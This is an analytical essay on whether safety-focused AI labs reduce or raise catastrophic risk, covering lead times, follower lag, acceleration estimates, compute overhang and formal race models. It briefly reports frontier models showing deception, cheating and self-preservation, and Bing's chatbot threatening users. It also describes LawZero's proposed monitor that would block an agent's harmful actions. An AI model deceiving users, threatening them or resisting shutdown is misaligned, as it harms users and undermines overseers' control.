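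A careful leader matters most in the intermediate scenario, where catastrophe is possible but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic said its role in that case would be to gather evidence of the danger and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent anyone from building it. It also said that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A leading company might therefore have to distrust its own reassuring results and give up an extremely valuable lead on suspicion alone.

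Mowshowitz judges Anthropic similarly. He thinks the company is great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if they are much harder. Anthropic can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". This seems right, so a comparison with OpenAI may show who ought to lead if somebody must, but not that the leader's methods will work.

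A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. The lead of under a month that CA23 expects might be enough to rerun some tests or repair a known fault. Researchers seem unlikely to solve alignment in that time unless AI systems are by then doing most of the research very quickly, in which case the researchers would be relying on the systems they had paused to check. The several-month lead that Amodei described in early 2026 would have been much more useful, but Anthropic used a good part of it on cyber safeguards.

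### What the frontier adds to influence

Safety researchers need access to frontier models, but their employer doesn't have to be the leading lab. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Someone still has to build the models and let the evaluators in, so the need for access is a good argument for having at least one cooperative frontier lab, but a weaker one for that lab being ahead.

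Amodei's best example of influencing rivals is hiring. When a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but worries that candidates may praise a practice to look like a good fit, and so mislead the other companies about why they chose Anthropic.

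The hiring mechanism depends on being an attractive employer, which a lab in second or third place can also be. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a lab that is behind, but less powerfully. This claim is much weaker than the remark about second place that Calvin objected to.

Influence on law is easier to observe. Amodei says supporting SB 53 was politically dangerous for the company at the time, and legislators can't easily dismiss a large developer that asks for regulation as ignorant of the industry. But the benefit depends on what the company asks for. Anthropic's leaked federal bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and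 left out some newer ideas. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He took this clearer position after weeks of criticism from people without a frontier lab, such as Calvin, so outsiders may have influenced it.

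Many defenders outside the companies value the founders' public warnings most. They say that without these founders, Google, Meta and Nvidia would have led the field, and their executives would have dismissed talk of extinction as science fiction. On this view, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis made concern about extinction respectable by admitting the danger in public. They may even have made a total halt more likely, though they oppose one, and some defenders think the higher chance of a halt would outweigh bringing superintelligence forward by several years.

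Critics answer that eminent scientists would have spoken up at the same stage whoever had built the impressive models. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT because he could no longer tell himself that serious risks were far off. Both sides can cite his example, because a capable model persuaded him, as the critics would predict, but it came from a lab started by founders who were worried about AI. Warnings from a company that sells AI also invite suspicion, and Amodei says they have led people to accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

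### The price in speed

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension. He thinks its record vindicates the strategy. But he does not say how much being ahead has accelerated the field or improved safety, and without at least rough figures for both, the claim that the safety gain outweighs the acceleration rests mostly on his judgement. Some defenders avoid this trade-off by arguing that earlier progress is itself safer, because it leaves less room for a sudden jump.

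The software researcher Andy Matuschak found the 2023 essay unpersuasive. In his notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, he complained that it hardly discussed incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, so a claim that they would resist needed a long defence. The Mythos delay shows that the company can resist these incentives at some sacrifice, but they have grown along with its revenue. Matuschak also asked why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of hiring is a partial answer.

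Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sets off two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. This could be a reasonable trade-off if those practices would be good enough once everyone adopted them. But he believes even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". If so, rivals could copy them all and still reach disaster, and reach it sooner.

### Entering without racing

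Yoshua Bengio's LawZero tries to do safety research without joining the race. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio promises to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, and says he started the organisation because frontier models were showing signs of deception, cheating and self-preservation. Companies currently train language models to continue text as a person would, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks this teaches models to please and sometimes to deceive. LawZero's main project is what he calls a Scientist AI, a model that would instead be trained to estimate what is true.

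Most of the training data could stay the same, but LawZero would mark which parts are facts, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, and which only record what somebody said. If many people say the Earth is flat, the model should attribute this to a false belief. When someone asks about a claim, the model gives a probability and indicates how reliable that number is.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compares the resulting system to a weather model, which predicts rain but has no preference about whether it rains. The system could work alongside an ordinary AI agent, estimate the chance that each action the agent proposes would cause harm, and block the dangerous ones. Bengio hopes to turn it into an agent later by asking it which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with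 conventional ones of the same size. It also plans to adapt existing open-weight models, which is faster but loses the mathematical guarantees that Bengio believes the full method can offer.

As of spring 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government help. A frontier-scale model would cost billions. By Calvin's figure, Anthropic's computing deals are worth more than 14,000 times what LawZero had raised. Critics therefore object that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier models advance so fast and cost so much to match.

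Bengio admits he cannot guarantee success. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, that he sees no better path, and that it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. These are good reasons to fund LawZero alongside other work, but they do not address the timing problem. Bengio also thinks the leading companies are too busy competing to try a different approach, which makes the timing look worse.

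Other labs might try LawZero's approach if it made their models better. Bengio suspects it could, since a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar problems. In that case, LawZero would be speeding up AI too. Safety researchers have long had a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models better behaved but also more valuable to sell.

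## How much sooner AI advanced because of these labs

One view is that the safety-minded founders changed little, because larger forces had already made an AI race inevitable. Their critics and defenders both assume that they mattered. By 2012 researchers were training neural networks on graphics chips that Nvidia sold to gamers, and the chips kept improving. The web supplied more text than any person could read. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and by 2019 Google was using a transformer model to interpret search queries, so there was commercial demand before OpenAI had anything to sell. On this view, the new labs did early what others would soon have done.

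A political version of this view is common in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His claim is about stopping now, so it is weak evidence about 2015 or 2021. Karen Hao reports that Chinese companies began funding giant models enthusiastically only after ChatGPT convinced them they could make their money back. If she is right, the founders helped create the Chinese competition that Bessent gives as the reason the US can't pause.

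People who agree that large language models were inevitable still disagree about whether the founders brought them forward by weeks or by years. Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on human feedback, leans towards weeks. He thinks fundamentals such as chips and money explain most of what happened. In January 2023 he complained that if GPT-3, ChatGPT, OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's money and Google's hesitation each get a large share of the credit for the AI boom, the shares add up to far more than 100%.

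He later qualified this, accepting that many causes can each have mattered somewhat, though only a few can have mattered enormously. For example, if AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have moved it by $10 billion, because their variances add up rather than their effects (100 × 10² = 100²).

### Estimating a delay from a follower's lag

The most useful evidence on how much these labs sped up AI is follower lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next reaching it. If the second developer worked independently and reached the capability L months after the first, it would have done so on the same date without the first, so removing the first would have delayed the capability by at most L months. The delay could be shorter, because the first developer's staff, money and chips would have gone elsewhere and might have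 sped up another developer.

The estimate changes if the second developer learned from the first. It may have copied a published method, trained on the first developer's outputs, or won a bigger budget because the first had shown that the idea worked. In that case:

delay = L + h − r

Here h is the number of months the leader's example saved the follower, and r is the number of months the leader's people and money would have saved the follower if they had gone there instead. We can observe only L. If there are several followers, the one with the smallest total sets the delay, so a single independent developer close behind is enough to keep the delay short.

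Release dates are also an imperfect guide to discovery dates, since companies often hold models back. The lag between two safety-minded labs measures the effect of only one of them. Anthropic was often close behind OpenAI, but its founders had gained their expertise there. Measuring the effect of the whole group requires the lag to the first developer outside it.

| Contribution | First | Early followers | Shortest gap |
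|---|---|---|---|
| Very large language model | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | Huawei's PanGu-α, April 2021; Naver's HyperCLOVA, May 2021 | 11 months |
| General assistant trained on human feedback | OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | Anthropic, April 2022; DeepMind's Sparrow, September 2022 | Under 3 months |
| Chatbot with a mass audience | OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, March 2023 | Under 4 months |
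| Reasoning model | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1 preview, November 2024; Google, December 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Coding agent from a frontier lab | Anthropic's Claude Code, February 2025 | OpenAI's Codex CLI, April 2025 | 7 weeks |

### Learning from human feedback

OpenAI and DeepMind developed this method in a joint 2017 paper. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot, a neural network learned to predict their preferences, and the robot learned to move in ways that the network scored highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. Human raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

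Christiano disputes the commercial importance of training with human feedback, even though it can make a small model more useful than one a hundred times its size. He argued in 2023 that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, that the remaining problems had cruder fixes, and that somebody would have developed human feedback once there was money in it. His "wild guess" was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

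Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that human feedback was what turned GPT-3 into a product. He said its great advantage was preventing the bad answers that had made earlier chatbots fail. An incident soon afterwards seemed to support him. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, insulted and threatened its users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. That guess was never confirmed, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply used poor training data.

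They also disagreed about who else would have done it. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have used something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. The other early adopters had ties to OpenAI too. Anthropic's founders came from there, and so did Irving, a senior author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper. The short lags in the table therefore do not show how long outsiders would have taken. But imitation was a decent substitute for human feedback, so a delay in developing human feedback would probably have caused a shorter delay in useful chatbots.

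### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that neural networks' errors fall predictably as training data grows. In a 2020 paper, OpenAI researchers extended this to much larger language models and to computing power. They found that each tenfold increase in computation lowered a model's loss in predicting text by about 11% (a power law with an exponent of about −0.05), and that this trend held over many such increases.

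Baidu's finding had been public for two years, and nobody had spent a very large sum on the strength of it. Google had trained a language model with 11 billion parameters by late 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. GPT-3 was ten times larger than Microsoft's. OpenAI's willingness to spend so much on the expectation that a trend would continue seems to have been the rarer contribution.

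The first companies to match GPT-3's size took about a year and could read its paper, so the delay without OpenAI could have been much longer. Hao's reporting supports a long delay. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Hao writes that Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and had to scrape together their own. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China, however good, would have got even $1 billion for a technology whose purpose it could not yet describe.

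Her account probably understates how far Google had gone. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, it published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that had taken about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Google's leaders may not have grasped the commercial stakes, but they were paying for very large models. GPT-3 may have prompted some of that spending, but a company with the transformer, its own AI chips and several ambitious research teams would be unlikely to stand still for five years. It seems more reasonable to guess that OpenAI sped up this step by one or two years, which is probably the largest single acceleration for which there is decent evidence.

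### ChatGPT and Google's alarm

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, other companies had chatbots that were nearly as capable. Google had shown LaMDA in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind it left, frustrated that Google would not release it, and opened their own chatbot service, Character.AI, to the public in September 2022. Anthropic had built Claude but not yet released it.

ChatGPT changed other companies' beliefs about demand. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to AI products. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Verge that month that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to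 Google. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April, and released Gemini in December.

Google opened Bard to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Google was hurrying because of ChatGPT, so the gap doesn't show how long it would have taken to launch a chatbot otherwise. Nearly all of the delay here is in h, the part that nobody can observe.

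Investors and chip buyers moved nearly as fast. Private investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, although private investment in AI as a whole fell, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from $15.0 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion the following year. The AI computing capacity that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold during 2023, then about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

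Habryka and Christiano each estimated how much sooner powerful AI might arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by $10 billion, out of $200–500 billion in 2023. Christiano thought an increase of that size, 2–5%, might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two, and put the release's total effect at one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as likely as the average AI dollar to speed up general AI, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more.

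They were estimating the effect of one release, assuming that OpenAI still existed and would release GPT-4 four months later. Christiano argued that GPT-4 would have closed the gap between what models could do and what people thought they could do, if nothing else had closed it first. That seems right, and it makes even 16 weeks seem a high estimate of the effect of releasing ChatGPT. His argument doesn't apply to the larger question of how much these labs sped up AI, because without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-4 either. Character.AI's launch shows that public chatbots were coming anyway, but a small start-up would have been less likely to alarm Google.

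### Reasoning models, and a worked example

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the steps lead to a correct solution to, for example, a maths problem. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It kept the method secret but published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning before each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025 it released R1 and published the method and weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. L is therefore 69 days if measured to DeepSeek's preview and 130 days if measured to the full release.

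In February 2024, before o1 came out, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematics that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. If DeepSeek would have made R1 on the same schedule without o1, removing OpenAI in 2024 would have delayed reasoning models by four months at most. But DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits o1 with first showing the benefit of longer reasoning. If that knowledge saved DeepSeek six months of trying other things, the delay would have been about ten months. OpenAI may also have influenced DeepSeek's founding, since the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng started the company in 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

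Google's own work narrows the range. In July 2024 its researchers used reinforcement learning to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal level. In August researchers from Berkeley and Google published a paper on giving language models more computation when they answer. Google released an experimental reasoning model on 19 December, 14 weeks after o1-preview. It probably needed little help from o1 to have the idea, though o1 may well have hurried the release. A delay of three to six months without o1 therefore seems plausible.

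Such a delay would have set back later progress by less than its full length. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it links the change to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. If reasoning models caused all of the speed-up, getting them four months late would have meant four months at roughly half speed, or a loss of about two months of progress. The true figure is probably lower, because the speed-up is estimated to have begun five months before o1-preview, so something else may have contributed.

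The total delay is also not the sum of the delays for each contribution. A developer that is a year late with large language models might need only six months more to reach reasoning models, because it can buy better chips and other researchers have kept publishing in the meantime.

### Coding agents

Coding agents are the best test of Anthropic's own effect, because by 2025 its founders had been away from OpenAI for four years. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the program and tries again when something fails. Anthropic did not invent the idea. The start-up Cognition had presented its agent Devin in March 2024, and open-source versions existed too. Anthropic contributed a series of models good enough to make such agents widely useful. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 identifies two possible breaks in the trend of AI progress,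 first reasoning models and then the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but considers the second more debatable.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Opus 4.5 had come out nine months earlier. OpenAI was much closer behind Anthropic, and had its own models, staff and reasons to build a coding agent. Without Anthropic, useful agents would probably have come a few months later at most, unless Anthropic's revenue was what persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on them.

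Advancing a few months sooner could matter more in AI than in other fields, because coding agents speed up AI research itself. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs ideas and chips. At that rate, having the tools two months early adds nine to twelve days of progress. The gain rises as agents take over more of the research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year, and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that AI's share was below half, because the company also added chips for experiments.

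### How much one lab's ideas matter now

Leads on Epoch AI's index have become short. The two longest on record are GPT-4's, which lasted about a year, and o1's, which lasted a little over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and a typical model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with a score of 166, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Astra scored 169, and the three-point difference is roughly six weeks of progress if converted at the rate implied by the gap between open and closed models.

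Developers outside the leading American companies are further back:

- Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, Epoch AI found.
- The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months (or eight points) since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.
- Britain's AI Security Institute puts the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported.

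These averages depend on the test and the method. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the lag for open-weight models at six to seven months. Researchers can compare a lagging model with the next leader above it, the one below it, or a smooth trend line. As scaling01 points out, a smooth line hides sudden breaks, which we most need to see when judging whether a particular invention mattered.

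If no lab's progress depended on the labs ahead of it, removing any one leading lab today would delay the frontier by a few weeks, and removing all the American ones would delay it by about seven months. The seven-month estimate is certainly too low, because Chinese developers read American papers and, by many accounts, train on the outputs of American models. The estimate of a few weeks may be fairly close, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have the people and chips to continue without the others.

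Better algorithms, rather than more chips, account for most of the recent growth in AI capability, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the people behind the 2020 scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have usually overestimated such figures. His examples include Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Their loss after pretraining was nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The improvement came from later training, mostly reinforcement learning.

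This weakens the simplest argument that AI progress was inevitable. If better algorithms matter more than bigger training runs, a growing supply of chips does not by itself produce more capable models, because someone has to think of the improvements. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic cofounder, says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. But Anthropic cannot see its rivals' training data, and any advantage it has over them has not kept them more than a few weeks behind. Good ideas seem either to spread quickly or to occur to several groups at about the same time.

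Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. If a lab with a third of the world's frontier researchers vanished, its people left the field, and its rivals took over its chips, labour would fall to two thirds and the pace of software progress would fall to (2/3)^0.55, or about 80%, of its previous level. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of all AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress would slow by roughly 12–16%, or six to eight weeks of progress lost each year.

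This estimate is crude. It assumes that everyone in the lab would otherwise have left AI, when many would have gone to Google. Labs also duplicate a lot of one another's work, which makes the loss smaller, but a few people may contribute far more than their share of the headcount, which makes it larger. A loss of six to eight weeks a year would matter without being decisive, and it would add up over a decade.

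### Was an earlier start safer?

Some of the people who sped up AI argue that this was good. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that the safest combination was an early arrival of AGI and a slow "takeoff", meaning a gradual rise from the first AGI to much stronger systems. He argued that an earlier start would leave less of a compute overhang, and so less room for a sudden jump. Christiano had made a similar argument a month earlier in defence of his work on human feedback. He preferred a world where training a transformative model costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because the cheaper world leaves more room for spending to jump. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of delaying AI.

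The argument depends on chips accumulating whether or not anyone trains large models. Better chips would have come anyway, and by late 2026 buyers might have got three or four times as much computation for the same money as in 2022. But the growth rates Bogaart and colleagues report imply that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown roughly seventyfold since the end of 2022. Nearly all of that growth came from companies buying more chips because of the AI boom.

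Big technology companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count, and their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on Fortune's figures. In January 2025, Altman joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Without this boom, a developer that began scaling in 2028 could have bought better chips, but it would not have found millions of them already installed in buildings with enough power. It would have had to wait for factories and power lines to be built, which would also have slowed its takeoff.

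Altman's defenders can point out that very little of this capacity sits idle, so there isn't much of an overhang if the term means unused chips. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power.

But companies can move chips from one use to another, and judging by Kaplan's figures, they could move many. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which xAI had assembled by 2024, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at ordinary efficiency. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost around $140 million, a small fraction of Christiano's $10 billion. The very largest models cost more. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the figures as bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring big clusters, and Vladimir Nesov replied that Claude Fable and Mythos had probably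 exceeded 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that Anthropic's next big model would need about 15 times that number. Even so, a company that owns millions of chips could quickly multiply the size of its training runs if it thought the result was worth losing some customers.

A large stock of chips also makes sudden progress in software easier. A lab that found a much better training method, or whose AI systems became able to do most AI research, could use the advance on hardware that is already running. McCandlish expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress even without much larger training runs. The boom has therefore increased the risk of sudden progress, one of the dangers that an early start was supposed to reduce.

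A better reason to welcome the early start is that it gave safety researchers and legislators extra years with weaker systems. But Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen on systems close to the dangerous ones. If he is right, early access to GPT-3 was less useful than time with the models of 2026. Developers are replacing those models faster than they replaced earlier ones, so the early start has not yet given anyone much time with each.

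## What models of races say about adding a cautious competitor

A new lab may change how carefully other labs work even if it has little effect on when powerful AI arrives. That effect is hard to observe in the real industry but easy to study in a mathematical model, where researchers can add a competitor and compare the results. Researchers were doing this for AI by 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, and economists published a burst of new models in 2026.

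The models are far too simple to give a believable probability of disaster. They are useful for finding which assumptions make an extra competitor dangerous, since people can argue about whether those assumptions fit the AI industry.

### When a third team joins two

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

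A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill matters more when μ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage when μ is 1 and a much smaller one when μ is 4.

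Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, they all pick the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two balance at s = μ/(en), so:

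disaster risk = 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and 0 otherwise

Extra teams make this race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its carelessness, but it gains just as much from being careless.

With μ = 1 and enmity fixed at e = 0.5, the risk is 0 for two teams, 33% for three and 60% for five. But if the third team's arrival lowers everyone's enmity from 1/2 to 1/3, en is 1 again and the risk returns to 0. In general, a newcomer that brings the number of teams to n has to lower enmity by a fraction 1/n of its previous value to cancel the effect of its own arrival, which is a third for the third team but only a sixth for the sixth.

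The effect of an extra team also depends on what the teams know. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| No team's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
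| Only its own capability | 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 4 | 12% | 17% | 27% |

An extra team lowers the risk in only one row, where teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with three teams than with two, so the risk falls from 4.7% to 3.1%. A fourth team makes almost no difference, and a fifth raises the risk again.

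When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. More teams usually mean a closer runner-up, which leaves less room for precautions. The leading AI labs publish test scores and are often weeks apart, so the rows where teams know everyone's capability probably describe them better than the row with the exception.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualify this in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, teams take less care over safety when they learn they are close together and more when they learn they are far apart. They found that public information is worse than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

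### A newcomer that really is careful

All the teams in the 2013 model are alike, so the third is as willing to cut corners as the other two. Armstrong and colleagues didn't work out what happens if it is more careful, but their model can be used to calculate this. When no team knows any team's capability, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, adding a third team that is known to always take full precautions means each of the original two does best by lowering its safety from 1 to about 0.85. The overall risk is then 12%.

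That is much lower than the 33% with an ordinary third team, but higher than the 0% with no third team. The careful team never causes a disaster itself, but it lowers the other teams' chances of winning, so they have less to lose by being careless. It also gives them one more rival to beat. The harm disappears if the original teams' enmity towards the newcomer is 1/6 or less, meaning they would hardly mind losing to it.

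The result is different if the race is already reckless. With e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Adding a perfectly careful third team leaves the risk at 50%, because that team wins only about 4% of the time. This supports the remark about second place that Calvin objected to, at least for a lab whose only contribution is its own good behaviour. Such a lab could lower the risk only by being much more capable than its rivals or by changing how they behave.

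### Why the models disagree about numbers

In the 2013 model, only the winner's carelessness matters. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that any competitor can cause the catastrophe. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond an unknown limit it destroys everyone, so whether the catastrophe happens depends on the least restricted version.

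A player that is stricter than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they match its rivals'. In equilibrium, all players are therefore equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on how much the most motivated player wants to win. A careful entrant doesn't make the others more careful by setting an example, but an entrant that wants to win more than any existing player makes everyone more reckless. Someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on beating a careless rival could easily want to win that much.

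Polborn found that two is the most dangerous number of competitors. If π is the value of winning to the keenest player (with catastrophe at −1 and losing at 0) and α measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology, the risk in the safest equilibrium of his numerical example is:

risk = 1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

With π = 0.1 and α = 3, this gives 6.7% for two players, 6.1% for three and 4.5% for five. A single developer would take no risk, because it would win anyway. With more rivals, a player that loosens its safety slightly is less likely to change who wins, but a catastrophe is nearly as bad for it as before. In the 2013 model, a developer that was unlikely to win had little to lose by being careless, because its carelessness mattered only if it won, whereas in Polborn's model its carelessness can kill everyone even if it loses.

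If Polborn is right, founding a lab to break one company's monopoly is the worst kind of entry, while joining a race that already has four or five serious competitors helps slightly. OpenAI's founders saw themselves as doing something close to breaking a monopoly, though Google always had some competition.

Polborn also coauthored a model with the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI will do it more harm than good. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit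 a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The fixed total is an important assumption, since a lab like Anthropic may also bring in new money and researchers. In this model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work, but not when the number of firms is above the critical number.

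Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also give the best theoretical support for a cautious entrant. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly and spending more on safety causes its rivals to slow down and take more care too, because they have less to fear from a competitor they know will be slow. A public project that puts safety first can have the same effect, and in some conditions leaves everyone better off.

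The effect requires a credible commitment, not just good intentions. A firm may sincerely plan to go slowly and still speed up when a rival gets close, and a rival that expects this has no reason to slow down. A promise is credible only if it is hard to break or if the firm would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A government laboratory with a fixed budget and nothing to sell might find it easier to make such a promise than a company whose investors expect it to lead.

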